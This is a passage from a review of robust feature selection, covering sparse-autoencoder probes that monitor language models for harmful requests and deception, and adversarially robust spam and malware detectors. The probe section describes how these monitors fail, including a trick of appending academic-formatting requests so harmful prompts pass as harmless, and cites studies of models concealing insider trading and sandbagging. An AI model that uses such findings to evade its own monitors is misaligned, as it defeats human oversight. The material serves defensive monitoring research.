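| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 3.5% | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network) | 2.4% | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| NODE (a neural network built from decision trees) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
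| TabLLM (a language model adapted to tables) | 2.2% | 4.2% | 6.6% |

With 40% of the features missing, LightGBM lost about six times as much accuracy as NODE, although both models had used all the features in training. A designer worried about broken sensors might gain more by switching models than by changing the feature set.

Like other scores based on lost accuracy, these figures favour models that were already less accurate. However, Cheng and colleagues report that models that did better with all features present also tended to do better with some missing. Comparisons at the highest levels of removal are also hard to interpret. Once every feature has been replaced by its average, a typical model receives the same input every time and so gives the same answer. Its accuracy then depends on how common that answer is. The boosted-tree model XGBoost lost 37.5% at that point and NODE lost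 17.9%, but these losses are weak evidence of how well either model copes with a broken sensor.

In TabFSBench, the loss also grew roughly in line with the importance of the missing features, measured by their correlation with the label. Selection methods discard the least important features first, so the remaining features tend to be the ones whose absence would hurt most. This suggests that a model trained on only a few selected features would lose more from each missing one, but TabFSBench doesn't test that directly, because none of its comparisons involve a model trained on a selected subset. Such a model would also learn different weights and have fewer features to lose.

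## Sparse probes on language models

A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that uses the activations at one layer as its features. To build a probe that detects harmful requests, a developer runs the model on labelled harmful and harmless requests, records the activations and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart.

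Probes are popular mainly because they need little computation. Tillman and Mossing (2025) point out in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that the model computes its activations anyway, whereas asking a model to judge each text takes extra processing. However, a probe may need many labelled examples, and those examples never cover everything users will write.

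Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar text. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model was 99.4% accurate on data like its training set, but it recognised none of the harmful requests in one new collection and only 1.2% of those in another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can also make probes for malicious requests fail.

A probe on raw activations is dense, meaning it uses thousands of features at once, some of which may reflect quirks of the training examples. Several research groups therefore hoped that a probe with a few well-chosen features would be more robust.

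### From activations to a handful of latents

Single activations are poor candidates for selection, because a model tends to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If $x$ holds the activations for one token (a word or part of a word), the SAE computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+c),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i\,d_i+d_0$$

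The first step multiplies the activations by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds constants $c$. The function $\sigma$ then sets all but the largest results to zero, which gives $z$, whose entries are called latents. The second step multiplies each latent by its own fixed direction $d_i$ and adds the results to a constant $d_0$ to get $\hat x$, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts both steps to keep $\hat x$ close to $x$ with few non-zero latents, and it needs no labels. Tillman and Mossing's SAE has about 512,000 latents, of which roughly 64 are non-zero for a typical token.

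Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable concept, such as a mention of a living room. A sparse probe uses only the $k$ latents that differ most between the two classes:

$$\left|\,\text{average of } z_i \text{ over positive examples}-\text{average of } z_i \text{ over negative examples}\,\right|$$

This is feature selection by a filter method, and it uses the same kind of score that Li and Vorobeychik used to rank words in spam. A probe that uses only a few latents can perform well on data like its training set. With plenty of training data, Tillman and Mossing's probe for harassment was competitive using just ten latents.

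### Eight shifted datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse probes on 113 classification tasks, mostly using Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024. When training and test data came from the same distribution, probes that used more latents generally did better, but they rarely beat ordinary probes on raw activations.

For eight of the tasks, the researchers trained probes on the usual data and tested them on 300 shifted examples:

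| Task | Shifted test data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician | Altered names, or cartoon characters | 3 |
| Whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room" | Text in another language | 3 |
| Grammaticality and logical entailment | Harder versions of the same tasks | 2 |

The paper compares logistic regression on the raw activations with one sparse probe per task, built from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Each probe used several top-ranked latents. The paper doesn't give the number for this test, but its other experiments mostly use 16 or 128.

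The dense probe often generalised better, but it's hard to say by how much because the paper plots the scores without listing them. Each score is an AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 300 examples, half of them positive, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026, so small differences on a single dataset could be due to chance.

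The two probes also differ in more than the number of features. The sparse probe uses the SAE's rewritten activations and is trained with an L1 penalty, while the dense probe is trained with an L2 penalty. The penalty probably matters least, since Tillman and Mossing saw no difference in performance when they switched penalties.

### Removing latents that look spurious

Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the sparse probes relied on spurious latents. For three tasks with poor results, they had one language model describe what each of the top eight latents responded to. A second model ranked the descriptions by relevance and was told to move latents down if they looked spurious given the coming shift. The researchers then trained probes on the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

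Cutting from eight latents to one raised AUC under shift by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. On the politician task, pruning almost certainly lowered AUC by 0.077. The main text says AUC "increases" by that amount, but it also concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix counts the task as a failure. Removing suspect latents therefore helped a little on two of the three tasks, even though the ranking used advance knowledge of the shift.

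The living-room task shows why pruning couldn't do much. The test sentences were in French, and these were four of the eight latents:

| What the latent seemed to respond to | Relevance rank | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms about computers and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
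| Laboratory equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The best latent in English lost about 0.35, roughly 15 times what pruning gained. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, this latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description was accurate for English text, so it gave readers no reason to remove the latent. The laboratory latent, ranked last, did about as well in French, since the difference between 0.64 and 0.65 is far too small to be meaningful.

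Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the latents' own failure to generalize, rather than spurious correlations. A dense probe may have used weaker signals that remain after translation, much as redundant features protect a classifier when one is missing.

### Too few latents or a faulty rewrite?

A sparse probe can lose accuracy because it uses few latents or because the SAE's encoding has already lost information. Training probes on the raw activations, on all the latents and on a few latents, using the same data, would separate these explanations. Any drop in accuracy from the raw activations to all the latents comes from the encoding, and any further drop with only a few latents comes from selection.

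Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using 4,046 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, which are text added to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from different collections, with different jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

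The dense probe on raw activations had an AUC of about 0.999 even under shift. The researchers then trained a dense probe on $\hat x$, the SAE's approximation of the activations. For a probe with weights $w$,

$$w\cdot\hat x=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,z_i+w\cdot d_0$$

so this probe is a weighted sum of all the latents, although it can't choose each latent's weight freely. Compared with the probe on raw activations, it lost this much:

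| SAE | Loss on ordinary test data | Loss under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The rewriting barely worsened the probe's performance on familiar data but worsened it considerably under shift. With the original SAE, the share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Nobody had selected any latents yet, so using few features can't explain this loss.

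Probes on a few latents also did worse than the dense probe. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on around 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on ordinary test data, but they were distinctly worse under shift. Smith and colleagues don't report how these probes compare with the one on $\hat x$, so the experiment shows that the rewriting matters but not how much selection adds.

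Their dense probe also benefited from data cleaning. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, which the researchers noticed because a latent for question marks separated the classes so well. They removed this and other formatting differences before training; otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned them too.

The choice of measure may also explain part of the contrast with *False Sense of Security*. Its probes missed most harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection that Smith and colleagues used in their shifted data. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples. If a shift lowers every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but harmful requests can fall below the alarm threshold and be missed.

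In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on different numbers of latents to recognise whether a question can be answered from a passage. They then tested the probes on other kinds of question, including equations with unknown variables. Adding latents improved accuracy on the original data, but on the other kinds of question the larger sets did no better than the best single latent, and some did worse.

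Dense probes weren't reliable in this experiment either. They reached about 90% accuracy on the original data, compared with about 80% for the best latents, but did badly on questions about celebrities. Heindrich and colleagues also found latents that worked well on some of the new datasets but that they had missed when selecting on the original data. This suggests that the choice of latents was a bigger problem than their number.

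### Experiments that favour autoencoders

An earlier study from Anthropic suggests the opposite. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages or written in encodings such as base64, the classifier that used latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one that used raw activations. On prompts written by people, the classifier that used raw activations did slightly better. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

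Their method differed in ways that could matter. They trained the SAE on extra biology text, and they used each latent's highest value in the prompt instead of its value at the last token. They also used an L1 penalty to select from all the latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues later tested SAE probes that used each feature's highest value across tokens, on 60 datasets without a distribution shift. These probes beat dense last-token probes on 19.6% of the datasets. When the researchers also gave the dense probes a better way to combine information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. Some of the SAE probes' advantage in Anthropic's results may therefore come from a weak baseline, though Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test the translated prompts.

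Bricken and colleagues also tested an evasion attack. One latent responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless training prompts. They made 900 altered versions of 300 harmful prompts by adding requests for things like abstracts and references. Both classifiers labelled almost all of the altered prompts harmless. The dense classifier had learned the same shortcut, so keeping every activation didn't protect it. Removing the latent and retraining made the classifier worse on several of the synthetic datasets.

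Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, trained probes for harassment and violence on English text or on one text format, then tested them on other languages or the other format. At the same accuracy on data like the training data, SAE probes did worse than dense ones on the new languages or format in two of the four cases. When the researchers added a question about the category to the end of the text and probed the activations after it, the results matched or beat the ordinary dense probe in all four.

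The clearest success comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that find personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to a shopping company's AI agents. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from training on real messages, so they used artificial ones. SAE probes lost much less performance than dense probes when applied to real messages.

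Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones, including a larger shift, many messages in Japanese and an SAE with only 32,768 latents. A larger SAE may split one concept across several narrow latents, which would make a small selection more fragile. The researchers describe no selection step before training, so their result supports using the SAE's representation in this setting but provides little evidence about keeping only a few latents.

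### Choosing directions that transfer

Features can also be selected without an SAE. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) applied PCA to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and treated the top 100 components as the available features. A probe on these components still depends on every activation, but the designer can drop whole directions.

They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds. One involved a model hiding insider trading in a report, and another involved sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The AUCs were:

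| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Top 100 components, trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

All of these probes except the last learned their weights only from the role-played examples. Dropping most of the directions therefore greatly improved transfer, at least when the researchers could use labels from the new setting to choose which to drop. A third test, about repeating a lie when questioned, was less informative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

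Choosing components was harder without those labels. Keeping those with the largest weights in the original probe, which selects for ordinary accuracy, gave about the same transfer as using all the activations. Keeping the components that varied most didn't work on the two harder tests. Selection worked better when the language model read examples at each end of a component and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. These results cover one model and one source of training data.

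### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that dense probes and SAEs both have trouble when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has activations, so the concepts' directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a model has two activations and three concepts. Concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−1, −1). The training examples contain either A and B or B and C, and a probe has to detect A. The straight boundary that lies furthest from both kinds of example gives the score $2x_1+x_2-0.5$, where a positive score means that A is present:

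| Concepts present | Activations | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | A present |
| B and C (training) | (−1, 0) | −2.5 | A absent |
| A and C (new) | (0, −1) | −1.5 | A absent, which is wrong |

In training, A is present exactly when C is absent, so the probe treats C as evidence against A. Another straight boundary would get all three right, but nothing in the training data favours it. With more concepts, there may be no straight boundary that works.

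Someone who knew the three directions could still solve the problem. If concepts can only add to the activations and at most two are present, A and C are the only pair that gives (0, −1). Sparse coding works this way, searching for the best combination separately for each input. An SAE instead learns a fixed rule for finding the combination, and it also has to learn the directions.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on artificial data with known concepts. Sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it was more accurate than a linear probe with up to 500 concepts (92% to 83%), but less accurate with more. SAEs gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

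To find the cause, the researchers kept the directions an SAE had learned but replaced its fixed rule with a separate search for each input. This barely helped, because many of the directions were wrong. In this artificial setting, the rewriting caused the problem, and a selection method can't fix it by choosing different latents from the same SAE.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text datasets with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding with learned directions, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. None of these tests involved new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations in natural text.

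## Choosing features with an attacker or a shift in mind

Ordinary selection methods never check how easy the finished classifier is to evade. Zhang and colleagues built that check into a wrapper method. To choose $m$ features out of $d$, their method looks for

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ G(\theta)+\lambda\,S(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{d}\theta_k=m$$

where $\theta_k$ is 1 if the classifier keeps feature $k$ and 0 if not. $G$ is accuracy on unaltered data, and $S$ is the hardness of evasion, the average size of the smallest change that gets a malicious input past the classifier. The designer uses $\lambda$ to set how much accuracy to give up for a classifier that is harder to evade.

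### Simulating an attack at every step

The method uses forward selection or backward elimination. At each step, it trains a classifier on every set it can make by adding or dropping one feature, estimates $G$ and $S$ for each by cross-validation, and keeps the set with the highest combined score. It repeats this until the set has $m$ features.

Accuracy $G$ can't exceed 1, but hardness of evasion $S$ can grow as the classifier gains features. To keep $S$ from outweighing $G$, the method divides $\lambda$ at each step by the largest $S$ among the candidates. Suppose adding "regards" would give an accuracy of 97% and a hardness of 4.0 words, while adding "cheap" would give 96% and 4.2 words, the highest hardness of any candidate. With $\lambda=0.5$, "regards" scores $0.97+0.5\times4.0/4.2=1.446$ and "cheap" scores $0.96+0.5=1.46$, so the method adds "cheap". With $\lambda=0.1$, it would add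 "regards".

The method estimates $S$ by attacking the malicious examples. Each attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score to the legitimate side of the boundary, then moves back towards the original example as far as it can while staying on that side. Because the attack can get stuck where the score is flat, the method also runs it from the nearest legitimate example and keeps whichever result is closer to the original. Word and keyword features can't take fractional values, so the attack changes them one at a time, trying those with the largest gradients.

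For the spam test, Zhang and colleagues used the TREC 2007 collection, which has 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They ran forward selection with a linear SVM on 500 candidate words, training on 2,500 emails and testing on another 2,500, and repeated this five times. They tried three values of $\lambda$ and chose 0.5, having decided that the share of spam caught without an attack could fall by at most one percentage point.

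They compared the method with ordinary forward selection at 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Without an attack, the two caught about the same amount of spam. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more at all four sizes, whether the spammer had perfect or limited knowledge of the filter. But changing 20 words was still almost always enough to evade the filter.

The PDF test used backward elimination with $\lambda = 0.9$ and an SVM with curved boundaries. The features were counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but not remove any. Each of the ten runs used 500 training files and 500 test files, and the test compared sets of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords.

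The new method usually caught more malware under attack here too, without a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered files. But the results varied much more between runs, and only a few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The evidence is stronger for an attacker with limited knowledge. In that case, the method did significantly better with 23, 46 and 68 keywords once the attacker added more than three keywords.

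Most of the keywords it kept were more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones. This makes sense when an attacker can only add keywords, because adding those makes a file look more malicious. It also suggests that a designer could favour keywords that are rare in legitimate files instead of simulating attacks, though Zhang and colleagues left that for future work.

A shortcut would help because the full method needs a lot of computation. Selecting sets of every size from 1 to 499 words out of 500 means evaluating 125,249 candidate sets. With fivefold cross-validation, that means training about 626,000 classifiers, not counting any trained to tune the SVM's settings. An ordinary wrapper trains just as many, but this method also simulates attacks on them. If it simulates one attack per candidate set for each of the roughly 1,250 spam messages in the training data, that adds about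 157 million simulated attacks.

Zhang and colleagues point out that selection often happens offline, where running time matters less. Even so, they first had to cut the vocabulary to 500 words with an ordinary filter method, so the attack-aware step chose only among words already selected for accuracy.

The simulated spammer also gains no more by replacing "money" with a dropped word such as "cash" than by deleting "money", so the method does not particularly favor keeping "cash". Merging substitutes into one feature beforehand, as Li and Vorobeychik do, would help.

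### The same number of features, different results

Zhang and colleagues compared feature sets of equal size, so their gains must come from which features the classifier kept. Other experiments show how large this effect can be.

*Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, to build feature sets that hold up against both noise and attacks. In one test, the candidate features were the internal activations of two image networks, one trained normally and one trained to resist attacks. Features chosen by the lasso gave 94.4% accuracy on unaltered images but 7.3% under attack, while Robusta's selection of about 30 features gave 90.9% and 36.7%. The test favoured Robusta because some candidates came from an already robust network, but the lasso had the same candidates and mostly failed to benefit from the robust ones.

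How a designer encodes a feature can matter just as much. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions of a PDF malware detector that used the same 135 features. One version used the features' actual values, and the other recorded only whether each value was zero. Both were attacked with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real file, then runs the result in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) to check that it still does harm. The version with actual values withstood 2% of the attacks, and the other withstood all of them.

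They also tested SL2013, a detector with 6,087 features, and its successor Hidost, which merges features with similar meanings and has 961. Hidost was meant to be harder to evade, but it withstood only 2% of the attacks, compared with 16% for SL2013. So merging features doesn't always help, and this comparison doesn't support the idea that fewer features are safer.

### Features the attacker has to keep

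Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing that feature alone would stop the malware from working. Each feature in SL2013 records whether a file contains a particular path through its objects, such as the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. If an attacker removes that script, the malware may no longer work.

To find the conserved features, the researchers deleted each object in a working malware file in turn and ran what was left in a sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the deleted object wasn't essential. They then replaced each of the remaining objects with a harmless one and ran the file again. A feature counted as conserved for that file only if both deletion and replacement stopped the attack. Results sometimes differed between files, so the researchers dropped a feature from the common list if it was inessential in at least three times as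 many files as it was essential in.

For SL2013, this left eight features, and a classifier that used only those eight withstood every EvadeML attack. When the researchers instead used the lasso to choose eight features, only three of them were conserved features, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. The lasso did not include all eight conserved features until the total was raised to 510.

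The lasso misses conserved features because it selects features that separate malicious files from harmless ones. Some conserved features don't do this well, since harmless files contain them too. Some features that do separate the two groups, such as a blank author field, result from malware authors' carelessness, and an attacker can easily change them.

However, the eight-feature classifier makes too many errors to be practical. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. Whether a feature is "conserved" also depends on how the detector reads a file. PDF files can spell out names such as "JavaScript" in numeric codes, and one of the detectors didn't decode them. The researchers rewrote seven names this way and evaded a classifier based on that detector's four conserved features every time, without changing what the malware did.

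Their better solution keeps all the features. They retrained each detector on simulated attacks that could change any feature except the conserved ones:

| Detector | Original | Retrained, any feature can change | Retrained, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% |

The figures are the share of 100 malicious files that the detectors still caught after EvadeML altered them. Holding the conserved features fixed also did less harm to accuracy on unaltered files. The detector with four conserved features, retrained in this way, withstood 98% of attacks that used the numeric-code trick. Knowing which features an attacker can't change was therefore more useful for making the simulated attacks realistic than for deciding which features to discard.

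### Features that can only go up

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) observes that attackers can alter almost any feature of a Windows program, but often in only one direction. Without the source code, they can easily add sections or imported functions to a program, but removing them is hard. A classifier is called monotonic if its maliciousness score never falls when a feature increases. If attackers can only increase the features, they cannot make a program it already detects look harmless by adding material.

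The guarantee depends on how the designer defines the features. An attacker who can't remove a suspicious string can still reduce its share of the total by adding thousands of other strings, so the guarantee holds if the feature is the string's count but not if it is a proportion.

Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features by hand that are hard to reduce, such as the number of sections, and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. The test malware came from 550 families, none of which were in the training data, so the AUC figures also reflect a shift to new kinds of malware. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on each of 200 malicious files that the detector had caught, and counted the files that withstood all eight:

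| Classifier and features | AUC | Files that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all of EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, 40 features chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest, EMBER features that no sample attack reduced | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, all of EMBER, trained on attacks | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, 40 features chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |

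With the 40 features, three of the 200 attacked files got past the random forest, compared with 38 with the full EMBER set. The k-nearest neighbours classifier missed every attacked file with the full set but caught 93.5% with the 40 features. No test used 40 features chosen for accuracy, so the gains could come from having fewer features or from having these particular ones.

For the third row, the researchers chose features without an expert. They collected 1,033 altered programs and kept only the features whose values never went down in any of them. This set did slightly better than the hand-picked one on both measures. However, all the attacks came from one software package and each was limited to a minute, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model would withstand slower or different attacks.

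Training on attacks while keeping every feature gave the highest AUC and stopped nearly as many attacks, so a designer who cares more about accuracy might reasonably choose that instead. The monotonic constraint provides the full mathematical guarantee, shown in the bottom row, but lowers AUC considerably. Without the constraint, boosted trees with the same 40 features had an AUC of 92.3% and withstood 99% of attacks.

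### Selection inside a neural network

These methods all concern attackers, but selection can also aim for stability under noise or a change of population. Shift-aware methods do this by comparing training environments, and some researchers use adversarial training for the same purpose.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, modify a neural network that selects its own inputs. In the original LassoNet, every feature has a direct linear link to the output as well as links into the network. A lasso-style penalty sets many of the direct links to zero, and a feature that loses its direct link also loses its place in the network. The new version trains on

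$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+r^{*}),y\big),\qquad r^{*}=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_2}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $r^{*}$ is approximately the most damaging change of length $\rho$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the altered inputs count. The idea is that features with an accidental link to the label tend to be more sensitive to small changes, so training will drop them.

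The most striking results come from lung cancer screening, with 1,264 measurements per person. When Huang and colleagues held the number of features roughly constant, test accuracy was:

| Features kept | Standard LassoNet | Adversarial LassoNet |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| About 250 | 62.1% | 76.4% |

Their explanation is that a tight limit forces the adversarial version to discard features that are useful but sensitive, leaving too few useful ones, while a looser limit lets it keep enough stable features. If this is right, a designer who wants robust features may need to keep more of them.

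The dataset is too small to settle which version is better. The test set was a fifth of the 87 people, so one person's result changes the score by almost six percentage points. At the feature counts that did best in validation, the adversarial version scored 76.4% and the standard version 72.1%, a gap smaller than the effect of one person's result. In one comparison, the standard version's reported accuracy is lower than both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two.

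With only 50 features, the adversarial version beat the standard one on all six larger public datasets, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. So a small set isn't always a problem, and 50 well-chosen pixels may be plenty for recognising digits. On coloured digits whose colours stopped matching their labels at test time, the adversarial version scored 51.7% and the standard one 47.3%. Both scores are poor, since guessing would get 50% in the usual two-class version of this test. None of these experiments measured resistance to an attacker.

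Another option is to train several classifiers on different feature subsets and let a random few of them decide each case. Meymani and Razavi-Far describe one such method, AREC, which adds features one at a time, choosing each for both accuracy and robustness, and trains an SVM on the set at every stage. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, rank features by how much the original classifier relies on them and how well it tolerates noise in them, then train ten classifiers on subsets of different sizes. Attacks that always succeeded against a single SVM succeeded 32.5% of the time against the ensemble. The rate was 35.6% without the random choice of classifiers and 51.5% without the feature ranking, so most of the protection did not come from the random choice. The test used one artificial dataset with ten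 features and 600 examples, and the attacker could learn about the system only by querying it. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

### Setting the feature count

Suppose a mail provider has 800 candidate features, mostly words, and wants to know how many its spam filter needs.

The provider first has to specify the threats it expects. Here it expects spammers to reword their messages after seeing what gets blocked, and ordinary mail to change over the next few months. A filter that resists one attack may fail against another. Tong and colleagues found that most detectors retrained to resist EvadeML failed completely against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features. The provider should therefore hold back at least one kind of attack for the final test.

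Next, the provider marks which features an outsider can change and estimates how long each change would take. It might estimate one minute for misspelling a word, five for rewriting a sales phrase and a day for setting up a new sending address. These estimates can be wrong or go out of date, as the numeric codes in PDF files show, and a new tool could cut the time for rewriting a phrase to a few seconds. The provider need not drop a feature just because it is easy to change, since it may still help catch the many spammers who don't bother to change it.

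The provider then trains filters of several sizes, each set to block 1% of legitimate mail, and plots how much spam each one catches with and without an attack. It measures the attack in the spammer's minutes of work, not as a share of the features. The simulated spammer edits the whole message, including words the filter ignores, and the provider recalculates the features afterwards. Otherwise the test would miss substitutions such as "cash" for "money".

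All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Features kept | Spam caught, no attack | Caught after 10 minutes of editing | Range of the attacked figure over 20 resamples | Caught six months later, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 21% | 9% to 37% | 78% |
| 100 | 97% | 38% | 22% to 51% | 85% |
| 200 | 97% | 57% | 48% to 65% | 90% |
| 400 | 97% | 71% | 67% to 74% | 91% |
| 800 | 97% | 72% | 69% to 75% | 91% |

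If the provider judged by ordinary accuracy alone, it would keep 100 features. It would lose no accuracy on today's unaltered mail, but under attack its filter would catch a share of spam 33 percentage points lower than a filter with 400 features would.

A curve can be flat because the attack is too strong or too weak to show differences between the filters. If spammers had an hour instead of ten minutes, every filter might catch about 3%, making 50 features look as good as 800. Under a very weak attack, the filters might look equally good because they all catch nearly everything. The provider should therefore try several budgets and look at the ones where the filters differ. A weak search for evasions can also make the comparison misleading, since it may fail against some filters for reasons that wouldn't stop a real spammer.

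For the last column, the provider tests the filters on mail from a later period, much as a hospital could test a model on patients from another site. The curve for the later mail levels off at about 200 features, so the provider needs more features to handle drift than for ordinary accuracy, but fewer than to withstand the attack. However, one later period shows only one kind of change, and the provider can learn little from six quiet months about what happens when a new type of scam appears. Once the provider has used that period to choose the feature count, it needs mail from another period to measure how well the chosen filter performs.

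The provider also repeats the whole selection on resampled training mail to see how much the results depend on which emails it includes. With 100 features, the share of spam caught under attack ranges from 22% to 51% across runs, so a single run could be misleading. With 400, the range is narrow and overlaps heavily with the range for 800. Stability measures can also show how much the selected words change from run to run.

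But a stable selection can still be a bad one. On a set of spam data, Wang and colleagues tested a method designed to pick the same features from every resample. Its features gave 91.7% accuracy on unaltered emails and 18.1% under attack, while Robusta's gave 77.3% and 68.0%. Resampling can't reveal a weakness that every sample shares, including the effects of a large poisoning campaign. (Robusta kept only four features on these data. The attack limited the change to each feature, not the total, which tends to favour small sets.)

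Finally, the provider keeps the smallest feature set at which all three accuracy curves have levelled off. Ordinary accuracy levels off at 100 features, accuracy on later data at about 200, and accuracy under attack at 400, so the provider keeps 400. Whether 71% and 72% count as level depends on the amount of test data. With 1,000 spam messages, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 100 messages, the standard error is 4.5 points, and even a real gain of several points could go unnoticed.

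The answer also applies only to the selection method that produced the table. If attack-aware selection caught 71% with 200 features, the provider could halve the number of features without lowering the detection rate. It should also compare the result with a filter that keeps all 800 features and trains on simulated attacks, since that approach did well in both malware studies.

Sometimes no feature set passes. If the attacked curve is still rising at 800 features, it hasn't flattened yet, and the provider may need to collect new features. If accuracy on later mail had instead fallen from 90% to 80% between 200 and 400 features, the two curves would favor different filters. The provider could then look for the features that stopped working and drop them. Or it could decide whether it loses more from spammers who adapt or from mail that changes on its own.
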